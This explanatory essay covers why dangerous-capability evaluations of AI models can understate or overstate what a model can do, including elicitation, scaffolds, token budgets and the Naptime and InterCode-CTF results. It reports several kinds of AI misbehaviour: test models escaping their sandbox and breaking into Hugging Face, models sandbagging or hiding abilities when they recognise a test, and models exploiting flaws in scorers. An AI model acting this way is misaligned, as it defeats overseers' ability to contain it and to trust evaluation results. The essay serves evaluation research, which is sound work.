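# Why tests for dangerous AI capabilities may understate what a model can do

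## How a test score can be too high or too low

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that would enable serious harm, such as breaking into a company's network or helping someone make a biological weapon. AI developers run these tests on their own models, and some governments run them too. People use the results to decide who may have access to a model and how strongly its developer must protect it.

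A test score can overstate or understate what a model can do. Between roughly 2018 and 2021, when researchers judged progress by benchmarks of language understanding, the faults they found mostly made scores too high. Tests for dangerous capabilities can give scores that are too low, because weak prompts, missing tools or an early cut-off can conceal an ability the model has.

A test score can be too low because the testers stopped the run too early. The AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that tests advanced models, runs a hacking exercise called The Last Ones on a practice network. The exercise has 32 milestones on the way to a final objective, and AISI estimates that it would take a human expert about 20 hours. Models read and write text in word pieces called tokens, and testers usually stop a run once the model has used a fixed number of them. AISI's *More compute,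 more capability* reports that no model completed the exercise with a limit below 30 million tokens. If the testers had set the limit at 10 million, they would have recorded a failure for a model that can finish the whole attack.

The failure shows what the model does when someone stops it at 10 million tokens, but it would be false to conclude that the model cannot break into this network. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report on AI abilities, makes the general point that a capability claim omitting how testers set up the model is really a claim about a testing configuration. The longer run matters more for judging danger, because a well-funded attacker need not accept the tester's cut-off. The short run is still informative because, as McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) note in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, results at small budgets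 indicate what people with few resources could do.

### When the scores were too high

*GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018) combined nine existing tests of English into a single benchmark, the General Language Understanding Evaluation. One task asked whether a sentence was grammatical, another whether a film review was favourable, and another whether two questions from the website Quora meant the same thing. Developers trained a system on the examples supplied, ran it on the test questions and uploaded its answers to a website, which published its average score across the nine tasks on a public leaderboard. The designers deliberately included some tasks with very little training data, so that a system could do well only by applying knowledge from one task to another. They considered this ability general understanding.

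Scores rose much faster than the designers had expected. The strongest simple baseline scored 63.7, and BERT, a Google model first trained on a large body of unlabelled text, reached 80.2. By early July 2019 the leading system had 88.4, above the estimated 87.1 for people without special expertise. *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019) therefore introduced a harder successor with eight tasks, including the two hardest of the original nine. Models passed its human baseline of 89.8 in about a year and a half. *DeBERTa* (2020), which describes a Microsoft model, reports a score of 89.9 on 29 December 2020 and 90.3 for a combination of several models on 6 January 2021.

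By then, as *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) recounts, the field had come to treat these benchmarks as a general marker of progress. It was easy to read "above the human baseline" as "understands English as well as a person". *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) warned that the average did not put machines ahead on every task. In the published table, the combined DeBERTa system led on three of the eight tasks and trailed on five. Most of its advantage came from one reading-comprehension task, where it was about nine points ahead. On average across the other seven tasks, people led by about 0.7 of a point.

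The human baseline was also limited. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) reports that for six of the tasks, the baseline came from 100 test items per task. Five online workers answered each item after practising on 30 examples, and the majority vote counted as the human answer. This is a reasonable way to check that a task is solvable, but it is weak evidence that a machine has overtaken people.

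The more serious problem was how the models got their answers. Several of the tasks tested natural language inference, in which the system reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and must decide whether the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradicts it, or does neither. Online workers wrote the hypotheses for two large datasets of these problems, SNLI and MultiNLI, because this was a cheap way to collect them. The workers read each premise and wrote one hypothesis of each type. MultiNLI was one of GLUE's nine tasks.

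Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained an off-the-shelf text classifier on the hypotheses alone, without the premises. There is no inference to make without a premise, so a classifier that has learned nothing useful should do about as well as always giving the most common answer. That strategy scores 34.3% on SNLI, but the classifier scored 67.0%. On MultiNLI's two test sets it scored 53.9% and 52.3%, compared with about 35% for the most common answer. It did better because the workers' habits in writing the hypotheses revealed the labels. Workers often used "no" or "nobody" when they needed a contradiction, and they made the sentence vaguer when it had to follow from the premise, for example by changing a dog to an animal.

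Gururangan and colleagues then split the test questions into an easy group, which the classifier given only half of each question had got right, and a hard group, which it had got wrong. They ran three leading models on each group. The best model scored 86.5% on SNLI as a whole, 93.4% on the easy group and 72.7% on the hard one. A score of 72.7% is still far better than guessing, so the model had learned something beyond the workers' habits, but less than its overall score suggested.

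*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) examines the shortcut of assuming that a hypothesis follows from a premise whenever the premise contains all its words. A model using this shortcut correctly accepts "The actor paid the judge" after "The judge was paid by the actor", but wrongly accepts it after "The actor was paid by the judge". In MultiNLI's training data, the shortcut gave the right answer in 2,158 cases and the wrong one in 261, so training on it did little to push a model toward a subtler rule.

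Their test set, HANS, contains 30,000 sentence pairs generated from templates. It covers this shortcut and two narrower versions of it, and in half the pairs the shortcut gives the wrong answer. They trained BERT on MultiNLI, and it scored 84% on MultiNLI's own test. On the HANS pairs where the shortcut gives the right answer, BERT scored between 95% and 99%. On the pairs where it gives the wrong answer, BERT scored 16%, 4% and 16% on the three versions, when random guessing would give 50%. Three linguists averaged 97%, so the sentences were not impossibly hard. Online workers averaged 76%, but their mistakes fell evenly on both halves, which suggests that the shortcut did not cause them.

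In the same paper, McCoy and colleagues also retrained BERT after adding 30,000 HANS-like examples to its training data, an increase of about 8%. The retrained model answered nearly every HANS question correctly, but its score on MultiNLI, the standard benchmark, rose only from 84.1% to 84.4%. MultiNLI scores were therefore almost the same whether or not the model relied on the shortcut.

They also checked whether BERT had just memorised the templates, by leaving some out of the added data. On sentences where subject and object change places ("The senators mentioned the artist", "The artist mentioned the senators"), BERT went from 0% to 100% without having seen that template in training. On sentences in the passive voice, it stayed at 0%. Although this work belongs to the literature on inflated scores, the original score for the swapped sentences, at least, seems to have been too low. BERT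 seems to have had an ability that the first round of training hadn't led it to use.

By 2021 one of GLUE's creators thought the correction had gone too far. In *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, Bowman (2021) complained that researchers still cited the failures of old models as though they applied to new ones. He sampled ten papers on the analysis of language models from a conference that year. None studied a model newer than summer 2019, and five studied only BERT. On a SuperGLUE task that requires working out whom a pronoun refers to, BERT did slightly worse than chance, while the newer DeBERTa got 96%. Bowman worried that people who underestimated current systems would be poorly placed to prepare for stronger ones. His complaint was about how researchers wrote up results, but a test for dangerous capabilities can understate a model's abilities earlier, while the model is still running.

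### What a dangerous-capability evaluation decides

An ordinary benchmark measures how well a model does a task, but a dangerous-capability evaluation also has to connect the task to a harm. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, frames the question as what a model enables a particular actor to accomplish, or in some cases what the model can accomplish by itself. The tester therefore has to name the harmful outcome, who might attempt it, what they already have, and which obstacle the model would remove. A model that explains uranium enrichment gives a novice very little, because the novice has no centrifuges. The result could be different for a state with a civilian nuclear programme, which already has nuclear equipment and expertise.

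Testers can seldom try out the harm itself, so they run the model on tasks that stand in for it, such as breaking into a practice network, and count the successes. Then they compare the result with a capability threshold, a level of ability that a developer or regulator has set in advance. If the model reaches the threshold, the developer must add stronger safeguards, such as restricting who can use the model or monitoring its use more closely. If the model falls short, the developer can release it with ordinary protections. The developer justifies that release with an inability claim, which is a statement, based on the test results, that the model cannot do the harmful task.

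When a release decision depends on a threshold, a modest measurement error can change the decision. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* gives a hypothetical example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. If the threshold were 20%, a developer who tested with 2 million tokens would release the model as it stands, while one who tested with 50 million would hold it back.

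The consequences can also arrive before release. CSIS describes an incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, in which models undergoing an internal hacking evaluation escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. Whatever went wrong in that case, anyone running such a test has to build the isolated environment before they know how good the model is at escaping it.

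### The parts of a test

A model's score depends on choices the testers make as well as on the model itself. Elicitation is the work of getting a model to perform as well as it can. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists common methods, and the simplest is a better prompt. A model that fails when asked for a complete solution may succeed when told to break the problem into steps first.

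A model on its own only produces text. To act on a computer, it needs a scaffold (also called a harness), a program that gives it tools, memory and repeated turns. In a hacking test, the model might write a command to list the machines on a network. The scaffold runs the command, returns the list and prompts the model for its next step. Scaffolds can do much more than relay commands. *Incalmo* (2025) describes one for attacking practice networks in which the model chooses only the broad steps and specialised programs do the detailed work.

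The token budget is the amount of text, counted in tokens, that a model may read and write during one attempt at a task. It is roughly like a time limit for a person. AISI estimates that a model needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, and millions for one that takes an hour. With a budget of one million tokens, a model may fail the hour-long task only because it runs out of tokens.

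An attempt is one independent run from start to stop; many papers call it a trajectory. If a model succeeds in one of five attempts at a task, its success rate is 20%, although someone who needs only one break-in might care more that it succeeded at all. A single attempt can include several answers. McFadyen and colleagues gave each model five attempts per task, and in each attempt they let it submit an answer, reconsider and submit another, up to a limit of 999 answers.

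Fine-tuning goes further than prompts or tools because it changes the model. It means training a finished model further on a comparatively small set of examples or rewards, as when McCoy and colleagues trained the ready-made BERT on inference problems. A tester might do the same with a few hundred solved hacking exercises. Whether this uncovers an ability or teaches a new one is debatable, but the distinction may matter less than it seems when assessing danger, provided the attacker can fine-tune too. Under one developer's safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), fine-tuning counts as elicitation alongside prompts and scaffolds, and testers should match their effort to the resources of the people they are worried about.

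That last condition makes it possible to define the error exactly. Take all the set-ups that a given attacker could afford, and write P(s) for the model's true success rate under set-up s. If the testers used set-up t, then

elicitation gap = (the highest P(s) among those set-ups) − P(t).

If an attacker could use everything the testers used, the score from a test with sound tasks and enough attempts will either match the attacker's best result or understate it. If the testers used more than the attacker could, as they might when the attacker is a novice with a cheap subscription, the score can overstate what that attacker would achieve.

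### The feared error changes sides

In the GLUE era, people wanted to claim that models could understand English, so the main worry was scores that were too high. Gururangan and McCoy and their colleagues found this error by showing that a model could get the answers right without understanding English. In hazard assessment, people often want to claim that a model cannot do something, which makes scores that are too low the bigger worry. To find that error, someone has to get the model to succeed at a task where the testers recorded failure.

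Showing that a model can do something takes less evidence than showing that it can't. If a model breaks into a practice network once, without having seen the solution, then it can break into that network. No number of failures is as conclusive, because they all come from the set-ups the testers tried, and someone may find a better one later. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) therefore treats a developer's own evaluation as a lower bound on what the model can do, since an outsider with a better scaffold or more computing power may get more out of it. Wrongly concluding that a model lacks a dangerous capability is most serious when anyone can download its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because the developer can't control them after release.

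*Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) gives reasons why current benchmarks can overstate or understate what a model can do. A task precise enough to score automatically is also precise enough for a developer to train on, and it leaves out many of the complications of real work, so the score can be too high. The score can be too low if the model stops because it refuses the request or meets a CAPTCHA, since neither shows that it lacks the ability being tested. Both errors can occur in the same evaluation. Wrongly concluding that a model is dangerous can lead to unnecessary safeguards and cut off users for no good reason.

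Developers' incentive to score well has also reversed. Wang and colleagues wrote in the SuperGLUE paper that the developers of influential models had used GLUE as a "showcase". A high score was good advertising, so teams tuned their systems to each task until the score stopped rising. Nobody needed to ask whether BERT's developers had tried hard enough, because competition on the leaderboard gave them a reason to elicit the model's best performance.

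A high score on a hazard test can delay a release or oblige the developer to restrict a product that it would like to sell widely, while a low score lets the release go ahead. This suggests that developers have a reason to prefer low scores, though that is an inference from how thresholds work. There are exceptions, since a company that sells security tools may be glad to advertise what its model can do to a network. Still, hazard tests mostly lack the competition that once pushed every score upwards. A developer can also get a low score without acting in bad faith. Good elicitation takes skilled people, time and computing power, and a developer who does less of it will tend to get the more convenient result.

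*Restricting the Model, Missing the System* concludes that credible assessment cannot be the developer's job alone and that independent testers need the means to do their own elicitation. Its argument is based on the limits of what a single company can find, so it would apply even to a company with no stake in the outcome. The case for outside testers is stronger when the developer's release date depends on a low score.

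## Three views of what a low score shows

Suppose testers ask a model to break into a practice network and it fails every time. Some people treat this result as the least the model can do and assume a determined attacker would get more out of the model. Others think the result probably understates the model's ability, but not by much, because the developer had already trained it intensively to follow instructions and use tools. Others worry more about the tests that models pass, since success in a simplified exercise may not carry over to a real target. A person can hold one of these views about hacking and another about biological weapons.

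### A low score as a lower bound

This view rests on the fact that testers can prove a model has an ability by seeing it succeed once, but can't prove it lacks the ability by seeing it fail. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that testers have no principled way to tell whether they have seen a model's best performance. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI.

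A low score is still only a lower bound on what a model can do, even if the test is repeated many times. If a model fails 100 independent attempts in a row, the testers can say with 95% confidence that its success rate is below about 3%, but only for the set-up they used. With another scaffold the rate could be much higher.

A failure still counts for something, and how much depends on how often testers miss an ability that is there. Let p be the probability, before the test, that an attacker could get the model to do the task, and let m be the chance that the testers would miss this ability. If a model without the ability always fails, then

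P(ability, given a failure) = pm / (pm + 1 − p).

Suppose testers start out thinking there is a 50% chance that a model has a dangerous ability, and the model then fails the test. If their test misses the ability one time in ten when it is present, the failure lowers that chance to about 9%. If it misses the ability eight times in ten, the chance only falls to about 44%, so the testers have learned very little. People who expect a large elicitation gap and people who expect a small one disagree mainly about how often tests miss an ability that is present.

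Several arguments suggest that m is high. Testers often have to finish before a release date, while attackers can keep trying for as long as the model is available. Researchers also keep publishing better techniques, which an attacker who starts a year later can use. Barnett and Thiergart add that a model can pick up skills from the material in front of it while it works. A model that narrowly fails each part of an attack in separate tests might therefore learn enough during a full attempt to complete it. Testers also look only for dangers they have thought of, and a model trained on genetic data as well as text might identify a biological threat that no person had considered.

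Some developers accept the main point. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out how the company decides which safeguards a model needs. It covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and the use of AI to speed up AI research, with two capability thresholds for each. A model that reaches the lower threshold, High, needs strong safeguards before release. A model that reaches the upper threshold, Critical, needs them during development as well.

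OpenAI designs its tests to approximate everything the attackers it has in mind could extract from a model. It says it uses the model's most capable settings, a version that almost never refuses, and the best scaffolds available, and adds fine-tuning if it plans to release the weights. Even so, OpenAI regards any one-time elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling", because scaffolds and elicitation techniques keep improving. It commits to watching for new techniques and reassessing its tests as needed.

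But a release decision needs an upper bound on what the model can do. In the same document, OpenAI allows its internal Safety Advisory Group to conclude that a model is below the thresholds if it scores below preset levels on automated tests. The introduction also states that, according to the company's evaluations so far, even its most advanced models could not yet pose severe risks without safeguards. Both are claims about what a model can't do, and a lower bound alone can't support either.

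*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a review of the 2025 version, objects that the whole purpose of these evaluations is to find an upper bound. It proposes adding a safety buffer to the score, based on a conservative estimate of what better elicitation, and perhaps better tests, would add. If a model scores 12%, the threshold is 20%, and the testers think better elicitation could add as much as 15 points, they would compare 27% with the threshold and treat the model as having crossed it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* also recommends safety margins, because dangerous capabilities could arise unexpectedly.

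OpenAI has since moved in this direction. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, repeats the lower-bound statement and adds a commitment to "appropriate safety margins", but gives no figure. OpenAI also reports there that it has sometimes treated a model as over a threshold without direct evidence, because it couldn't rule out that the model was.

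On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in a model called Astra. After further evaluations, it concluded in *Path to Astra* on 1 September that the model did meet the Critical threshold. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI had taken precautions before reaching this conclusion, monitoring all of Astra's tool use since 7 August, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

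Constantin also reports that OpenAI wasn't running this monitoring on the model that broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do. He didn't trace the mistake to any particular test, so although the incident shows that underestimating a model can lead to harm, it isn't evidence that poor elicitation caused the underestimate.

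Developers cannot use the lower-bound argument alone to decide when to stop testing. A score of zero is compatible with any level of ability, so no result could show that a model lacks a dangerous capability. A safety buffer solves this problem only if someone can estimate the likely size of the elicitation gap.

### The case for a modest gap

Some researchers think the gap between a model's test score and what it can do is usually small if its developer has trained it well. Companies earn money from models that follow instructions and use tools reliably, so they spend heavily on training for both. Much of this training is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times and whatever behaviour scored well is strengthened. Because this process is already a search for the model's best performance, the developer has drawn out most of the abilities that are easy to elicit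 by the time testers receive the model. For example, testers gain little by telling a model to make a plan first if training has already taught it to plan.

This view also has some experimental support. In 2024 METR, an American organisation that tests AI models, found that its own elicitation work produced smaller gains than OpenAI's additional training had. Even Barnett and Thiergart accept that future models' capabilities may be easier to elicit, because developers may train the models directly to act on a computer, making them less dependent on scaffolds. They call this prediction very uncertain.

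The argument works best for tasks that resemble the training tasks, with similar token budgets. Developers can most easily reward work that a program can check, such as code that must pass tests. They have put less effort into messier work, such as running a small shop, where it is harder to tell whether the model chose well. A model's mistakes on messier tasks may come from a lack of elicitation.

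People who expect a modest gap assume that, with better elicitation, the model would do as well on messy tasks as it already does on the ones it was trained for. If it can complete a programming job that takes a person a day but does badly at an hour of shopkeeping, they would assume it could potentially manage a day of shopkeeping. This gives a rough ceiling on the model's ability without a separate elicitation project for every kind of task. However, it requires judging which tasks are equally difficult, which is hard across very different kinds of work.

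They also doubt that results obtained with extreme effort show much about how dangerous a model is under ordinary conditions. Spending vastly more on each attempt may mostly reveal abilities that newer models will soon have at a lower price. And when an expert writes detailed instructions for a particular task, the model's success is partly due to the expert. An attacker without that knowledge couldn't have written the instructions, so the score would overstate what that attacker could achieve.

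One way to test the modest-gap view would be to apply every elicitation technique known today to the best model from a year ago. If large gaps are common, the old model should perform nearly as well as current ones. If it stays far behind, most of the improvement must have come from building and training better models.

Critics reply that nobody can list today the techniques people will discover over the next three years, so being unable to think of a large improvement now proves little. They also point out that developers have trained their models hardest on the skills customers want. Skill at programming probably carries over to hacking, which makes the modest-gap argument fairly strong for hacking. The argument is weaker for biological weapons, because developers have little commercial reason to train a model to help with them and they train the released version to refuse. Someone can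 therefore think the gap is small in general and still expect a serious effort to get much more help with biological weapons out of a model than ordinary use suggests.

A small gap matters more when the score is close to the threshold. If the threshold is 20%, an extra five points would put a model that scores 17% over it but leave one that scores 2% far below.

### The case that tests exaggerate the danger

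People who think tests exaggerate the danger argue that breaking into a practice network is weak evidence that a model could harm a real company. The exercise has a solution and a defined goal, and there may be no security staff trying to throw the model out. The solution may have been in the model's training data, or the model may have cheated by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program. Any of these can make a model look more dangerous than it would be in use.

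Real attacks also involve many steps, and testers tend to measure the ones that are easiest to measure. Suppose an attack has five steps, and a model succeeds at each 80% of the time in separate tests. If the steps are independent and one failure ends the attack, the whole attack succeeds only about 33% of the time. Making a biological weapon also takes physical work, which a written test leaves out almost entirely.

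If models can pass a test without having the real-world ability, passing does not prove that they have it. Suppose that half of all models have the ability and always pass, but 30% of those without it also pass. A model that passes then has about a 77% chance of having the ability. That is still a good reason for caution, but it leaves a substantial chance that the safeguards are unnecessary, and safeguards can have drawbacks. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring uses roughly 20% more computing power, and access restrictions can keep useful tools from people who defend networks.

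Barnett and Thiergart agree that success in one setting may not carry over to another. If a model answers 60% of the questions in a standard set on hacking, testers can predict a similar score on other questions from that set, but the prediction may not hold for real attacks, whose tasks don't come from the set. Barnett and Thiergart argue, however, that the model might do significantly better outside the test, because the test may have closed off routes that a real attacker could take. To show that overstated ability is the larger problem, researchers would need to compare test results with what models do under realistic conditions.

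A test that overstates danger can still be very useful for ruling it out. OpenAI notes that some of its evaluations can help show that a model is below a threshold, but that passing them does not establish that the model has reached it. A written test on fixing failed laboratory procedures might work this way. A model that does well may still be unable to guide a novice through the real work, but a model that can't answer the questions probably can't do so either. Failing a task that is easier than causing the harm is therefore stronger evidence of safety than failing one that is equally hard, provided that the testers properly elicited the model's abilities.

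Bowman criticizes underclaiming and warns against treating one model's recorded failure as a limit of the technology. This supports the lower-bound view more than the other two. Anyone who argues that models are harmless in practice should therefore check that the failures they cite come from current models.

But his evidence doesn't show that the elicitation gap is large. He compared the scores of two different models, BERT and DeBERTa, so we can't tell whether anyone could have got a high score out of BERT, the older one. His warning also doesn't invalidate the earlier findings about inflated scores.

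### What a person could extract, and what a model might do

*When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, defines a capability evaluation as a procedure that produces an upper bound on how badly a model could score on some measure of risk in a particular setting. The measure might be the number of hidden flaws the model inserts into a company's software each month. The developer builds a practice task resembling the real one, elicits the model's best performance on it, and uses the result to estimate the upper bound for the real setting.

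This is compatible with OpenAI's lower-bound statement, though the two sound like opposites. OpenAI was writing about abilities that may emerge as techniques improve, while Redwood Research asks for a limit on what can happen while the model and its surroundings stay fixed. If a model runs only on the developer's own servers, the developer can repeat the tests as techniques improve and act if the results become more concerning, so a limit that holds for a few months may be enough.

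Redwood Research then distinguishes two kinds of limit. Human-bounding elicitation estimates the most a person could get a model to do by prompting it, giving it tools or fine-tuning it. The developer hires a red team, people who play the part of attackers. If the red team is at least as capable as the attackers it stands in for, its best result is a reasonable ceiling on theirs. Redwood Research gives the example of 100 full-time contractors standing in for terrorists who act alone, who are probably fewer and less skilled. When someone publishes a better technique, the contractors can use it too.

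The comparison fails when the attackers are stronger than the testers or the model escapes the developer's control. Barnett and Thiergart say that testers can probably outperform amateurs but perhaps not a hostile state, whose best abilities are secret. Testers can gain an advantage by fine-tuning the model or using a version that doesn't refuse, but they lose this advantage if someone steals the weights. If the developer publishes the weights, the red team has to stand in for everyone who might work on the model, including people using techniques that don't exist yet. Redwood Research doubts that a developer could build a red team equal to the whole machine-learning research community.

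Generalization-bounding elicitation puts an upper bound on what the model might do if something in real use triggers dangerous behaviour that the tests did not. This can happen without a skilled attacker. The model may have done badly in the tests because it was sandbagging (deliberately underperforming) or because it kept some aversion to harmful tasks. It may also have imitated how a person would do the task when it had a better method of its own. Redwood Research notes that on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, AI agents checked their score about eight times as often as the human participants. An agent trained to copy the humans might well do worse than one using its own methods.

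Evidence for one kind of limit doesn't establish the other. If 100 skilled contractors can't get a model to carry out an attack, a less skilled terrorist probably can't either. But the model may have been holding back throughout, in which case the terrorist's failure wouldn't show what it might do on its own initiative. Conversely, even if a developer shows convincingly that a model never underperforms on purpose, a rich attacker could still build a better scaffold than the testers did, or fine-tune the model to do something it can't do now.

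The distinction also limits the modest-gap argument. Training rewards a model for doing well on tasks where its developer can recognise good work, so it is reasonable to expect little hidden ability on those tasks. It is less clear whether this holds for a model that behaves differently when it recognises a test, or that has found methods its developer hasn't thought to look for. Concealment could also emerge gradually. Elicitation methods that work on today's models could become less reliable as models improve, and the errors might look like ordinary failures for some time.

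### Where the views part

The effect of tools is the easiest to investigate, because testers can compare the same model's scores with a simple scaffold and an elaborate one. If the scores differed greatly even though the model already had thorough training in tool use, that would count against the modest-gap view. A small difference would support that view, but it wouldn't rule out a larger gain from a scaffold not yet built.

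The dispute about token budgets depends on whether a model's success rate levels off as its budget grows. If it does, the testers have some basis for estimating an upper limit, but if the rate is still rising when their money runs out, they have only a lower bound.

A model that has an ability can still fail a test because it refuses the task or conceals the ability. Testers can usually recognize a refusal from what the model writes, and they can avoid most refusals by using a helpful-only model, which is trained to follow instructions even when the request is harmful. Concealment is harder to detect because it can look exactly like a real lack of ability. Fine-tuning may bring out a hidden ability, but it is unclear how reliably it does so and how testers would know if it had failed.

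Better elicitation can't settle whether a high score means real harm, partly because the thresholds are vague. OpenAI's High threshold for biology requires that a model give novices meaningful help in creating a known threat. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* notes that it is unclear whether this means helping 0.01% of novices or all of them. Two people could therefore agree on every test result and still disagree about whether the model had reached the threshold.

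The last disagreement is over how much elicitation is enough. Someone who sees every score as a lower bound can always ask for more, while someone who expects a modest gap would stop once extra work brings little improvement. Someone who thinks the tests exaggerate would rather spend the money on making them realistic. As a possible compromise, testers could record how the score rose as they put in more work and forecast what ten times the effort would add. They would treat the model as over the threshold if the high end of the forecast crossed it. Others could then check this safety margin against later results, though a new technique might still produce a jump that the forecast missed.

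## How much prompts and tools change the result

Two teams can test the same model on the same task and get different scores because they put different programs, called scaffolds, around it. In published comparisons, the effect ranges from almost nothing to turning a failed test into a completed one. Differences in what scaffolds do during a run explain much of this variation.

### What happens in one run

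Many hacking tests use capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model has to break into a practice machine or decode a file to find a hidden piece of text called the flag. The scaffold sends the model its instructions: the task, the tools it can use and the format for requesting them. The model replies with text that includes a command, which the scaffold extracts and runs. The scaffold adds the output to a record of the run and sends the record back to the model, because the model has no other memory of earlier requests. The model then chooses its next action, and the cycle repeats until the model submits an answer or reaches a limit.

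A badly built scaffold can make the model fail the task at any of these steps. If the instructions leave out the goal, the model may work on the wrong problem. If the scaffold accepts only commands in a format the model doesn't use, correct commands won't run.

*InterCode* (2023) introduced InterCode-CTF, a set of 100 capture-the-flag exercises taken from a practice site for high-school students. In *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents*, Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues (2024) began with a scaffold that followed the original design. It cut the output of each command to 500 characters, showed the model only its last five actions and stopped the run after ten. They found that models often located the flag but ran out of turns before they could submit it, so these runs would count as failures even though the hacking had succeeded.

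### Project Naptime

In 2024 Meta released CyberSecEval 2, a collection of security tests, and concluded from the low scores that language models in their present state were unlikely to disrupt cyber attack or defence. Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security research team Project Zero, thought Meta had made the tests unrealistically hard. The model received the full source code of a program and had to reply immediately with an input that would break it. It couldn't run the program, and the required answer format left no room for reasoning. Human researchers form a guess, try it and adjust.

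Their scaffold, Naptime, lets a model do the same. It has a tool for browsing the code, a Python interpreter for calculations, a debugger that shows what the program does with a given input, and a tool for submitting a solution, which the scaffold checks automatically. Each attempt can take up to 16 steps.

Glazunov and Brand announced that the top score had risen from 0.05 to 1.00 on the buffer overflow tests, where the model must feed a program more data than it has reserved space for. On a harder group, advanced memory corruption, the top score rose from 0.24 to 0.76. These headline figures set Meta's results, from one attempt per task, against the best of up to 20 attempts with Naptime. Fortunately, Glazunov and Brand also ran Meta's prompt 20 times, which makes it possible to separate the tools from the retries. The scores for GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model of the time, were:

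| Test | Meta's prompt, 1 attempt | Meta's prompt, 20 attempts | Naptime, 1 attempt | Naptime, 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer overflow | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Advanced memory corruption | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.76 |
| The same, without an unintended easy solution | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.55 |

On buffer overflows, most of the gain came from the tools. Twenty attempts with Meta's prompt brought the score only to 0.20, and every success was partial, which a model could achieve by chance with an input of about the right length. On memory corruption, the tools added almost nothing when the model had a single attempt. They helped when it had 20, presumably because it could properly investigate a different idea in each one.

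Some of the rise in memory corruption scores came from a change to the tests rather than from elicitation. The table's figures for Meta's prompt come from a version of these tests in which Glazunov and Brand added a checker that makes a program crash reliably when its memory is corrupted. That alone doubled GPT-4 Turbo's single-attempt score, from 0.16 to 0.32, which shows that the original test had understated what models could do. But the new version overstated it, because many of the programs contained an easy way to cause a crash that the designers hadn't intended. When Glazunov and Brand removed it, the best score by any model fell from 0.76 to 0.58.

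The wording of the prompt also mattered. Neither prompt for the buffer overflow tests mentioned that the model needed to exploit a flaw. Adding one sentence to explain this raised the score of Google's small Gemini 1.5 Flash from 0.26 to as high as 0.72 over 20 attempts. But tools such as a debugger only help a model that is good enough to use them. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.21 with Naptime under the original wording and 0.19 without it.

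### The InterCode-CTF results

Scores on InterCode-CTF climbed in a similar way. In the original research, GPT-4 solved 40 of the 100 tasks. Google DeepMind then reported that its Gemini 1.0 solved 24 of 81, and took this as a sign of limited hacking ability. EnIGMA, a scaffold with interactive tools, reached 72 of 100. Turtayev and colleagues at Palisade Research later solved 81 of 85.

The models, the tasks and the number of attempts all changed across these four numbers, so they don't show one model improving with better elicitation. Turtayev and colleagues allowed five attempts per task. They also left out 15 tasks, mostly because these relied on internet resources that no longer worked. Even if all 15 counted as failures, they would have solved 81 of 100 tasks.

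Their own experiments include a cleaner comparison. In the original-style scaffold, OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 26 of the 85 tasks with one attempt each and 43 with ten. In the final scaffold, with GPT-4o doing all the planning and acting, it solved 79 with five attempts. The same model therefore solved 36 more tasks with half as many attempts, though each attempt could now last 30 turns.

The improvements were ordinary. The team had the model write down its reasoning before each action and make a plan partway through, and they installed programs that it had tried to use. The best version, which used a stronger model for the plan, solved 81 tasks. The team then removed single components from it and found that none was decisive. It solved four fewer tasks when they returned to ten turns and three fewer without the extra programs. The largest loss from a scaffold change was eight tasks, when they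 restored the original way of reading commands from the model's replies. A more elaborate method, which tried five possible actions at every step and kept the most promising, did no better than the simple one.

Turtayev and colleagues worried about contamination, meaning that the tasks or their solutions might have been in the model's training data. Their agent sometimes produced a correct flag for the wrong task, and they couldn't determine how many solutions it had memorised. Memorised flags could have raised the scores, but they don't easily explain why the same GPT-4o did so much better in one scaffold than in the other.

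### METR's 2024 experiment

METR found a much smaller gain than Palisade and Project Zero, whose initial set-ups had kept the model from working normally. METR started with a simple scaffold that already worked. It assembled 195 tasks, including repairing servers, building small web services and answering research questions, and gave the model up to 500,000 tokens for each.

METR first measured the effect of OpenAI's own post-training, which turns a raw text predictor into a model that follows instructions. In the same basic scaffold, the raw version of GPT-4 succeeded on 5% of the tasks and the June 2023 release on 30%. METR then tried to improve on that release by adding tools for browsing and editing files and by reworking the prompts. In the most sophisticated version, the model proposed eight actions at every step, and a second model, trained on 8,947 human ratings, picked the best.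 The success rate rose to 38%.

That gain of eight points wasn't statistically significant. METR gives a margin of about six points either way for each score. If the errors in the two scores are independent, the results are consistent with a true gain of about zero to 16 points. The experiment is evidence against an enormous gap on these tasks, but not against one large enough to put a model over a threshold.

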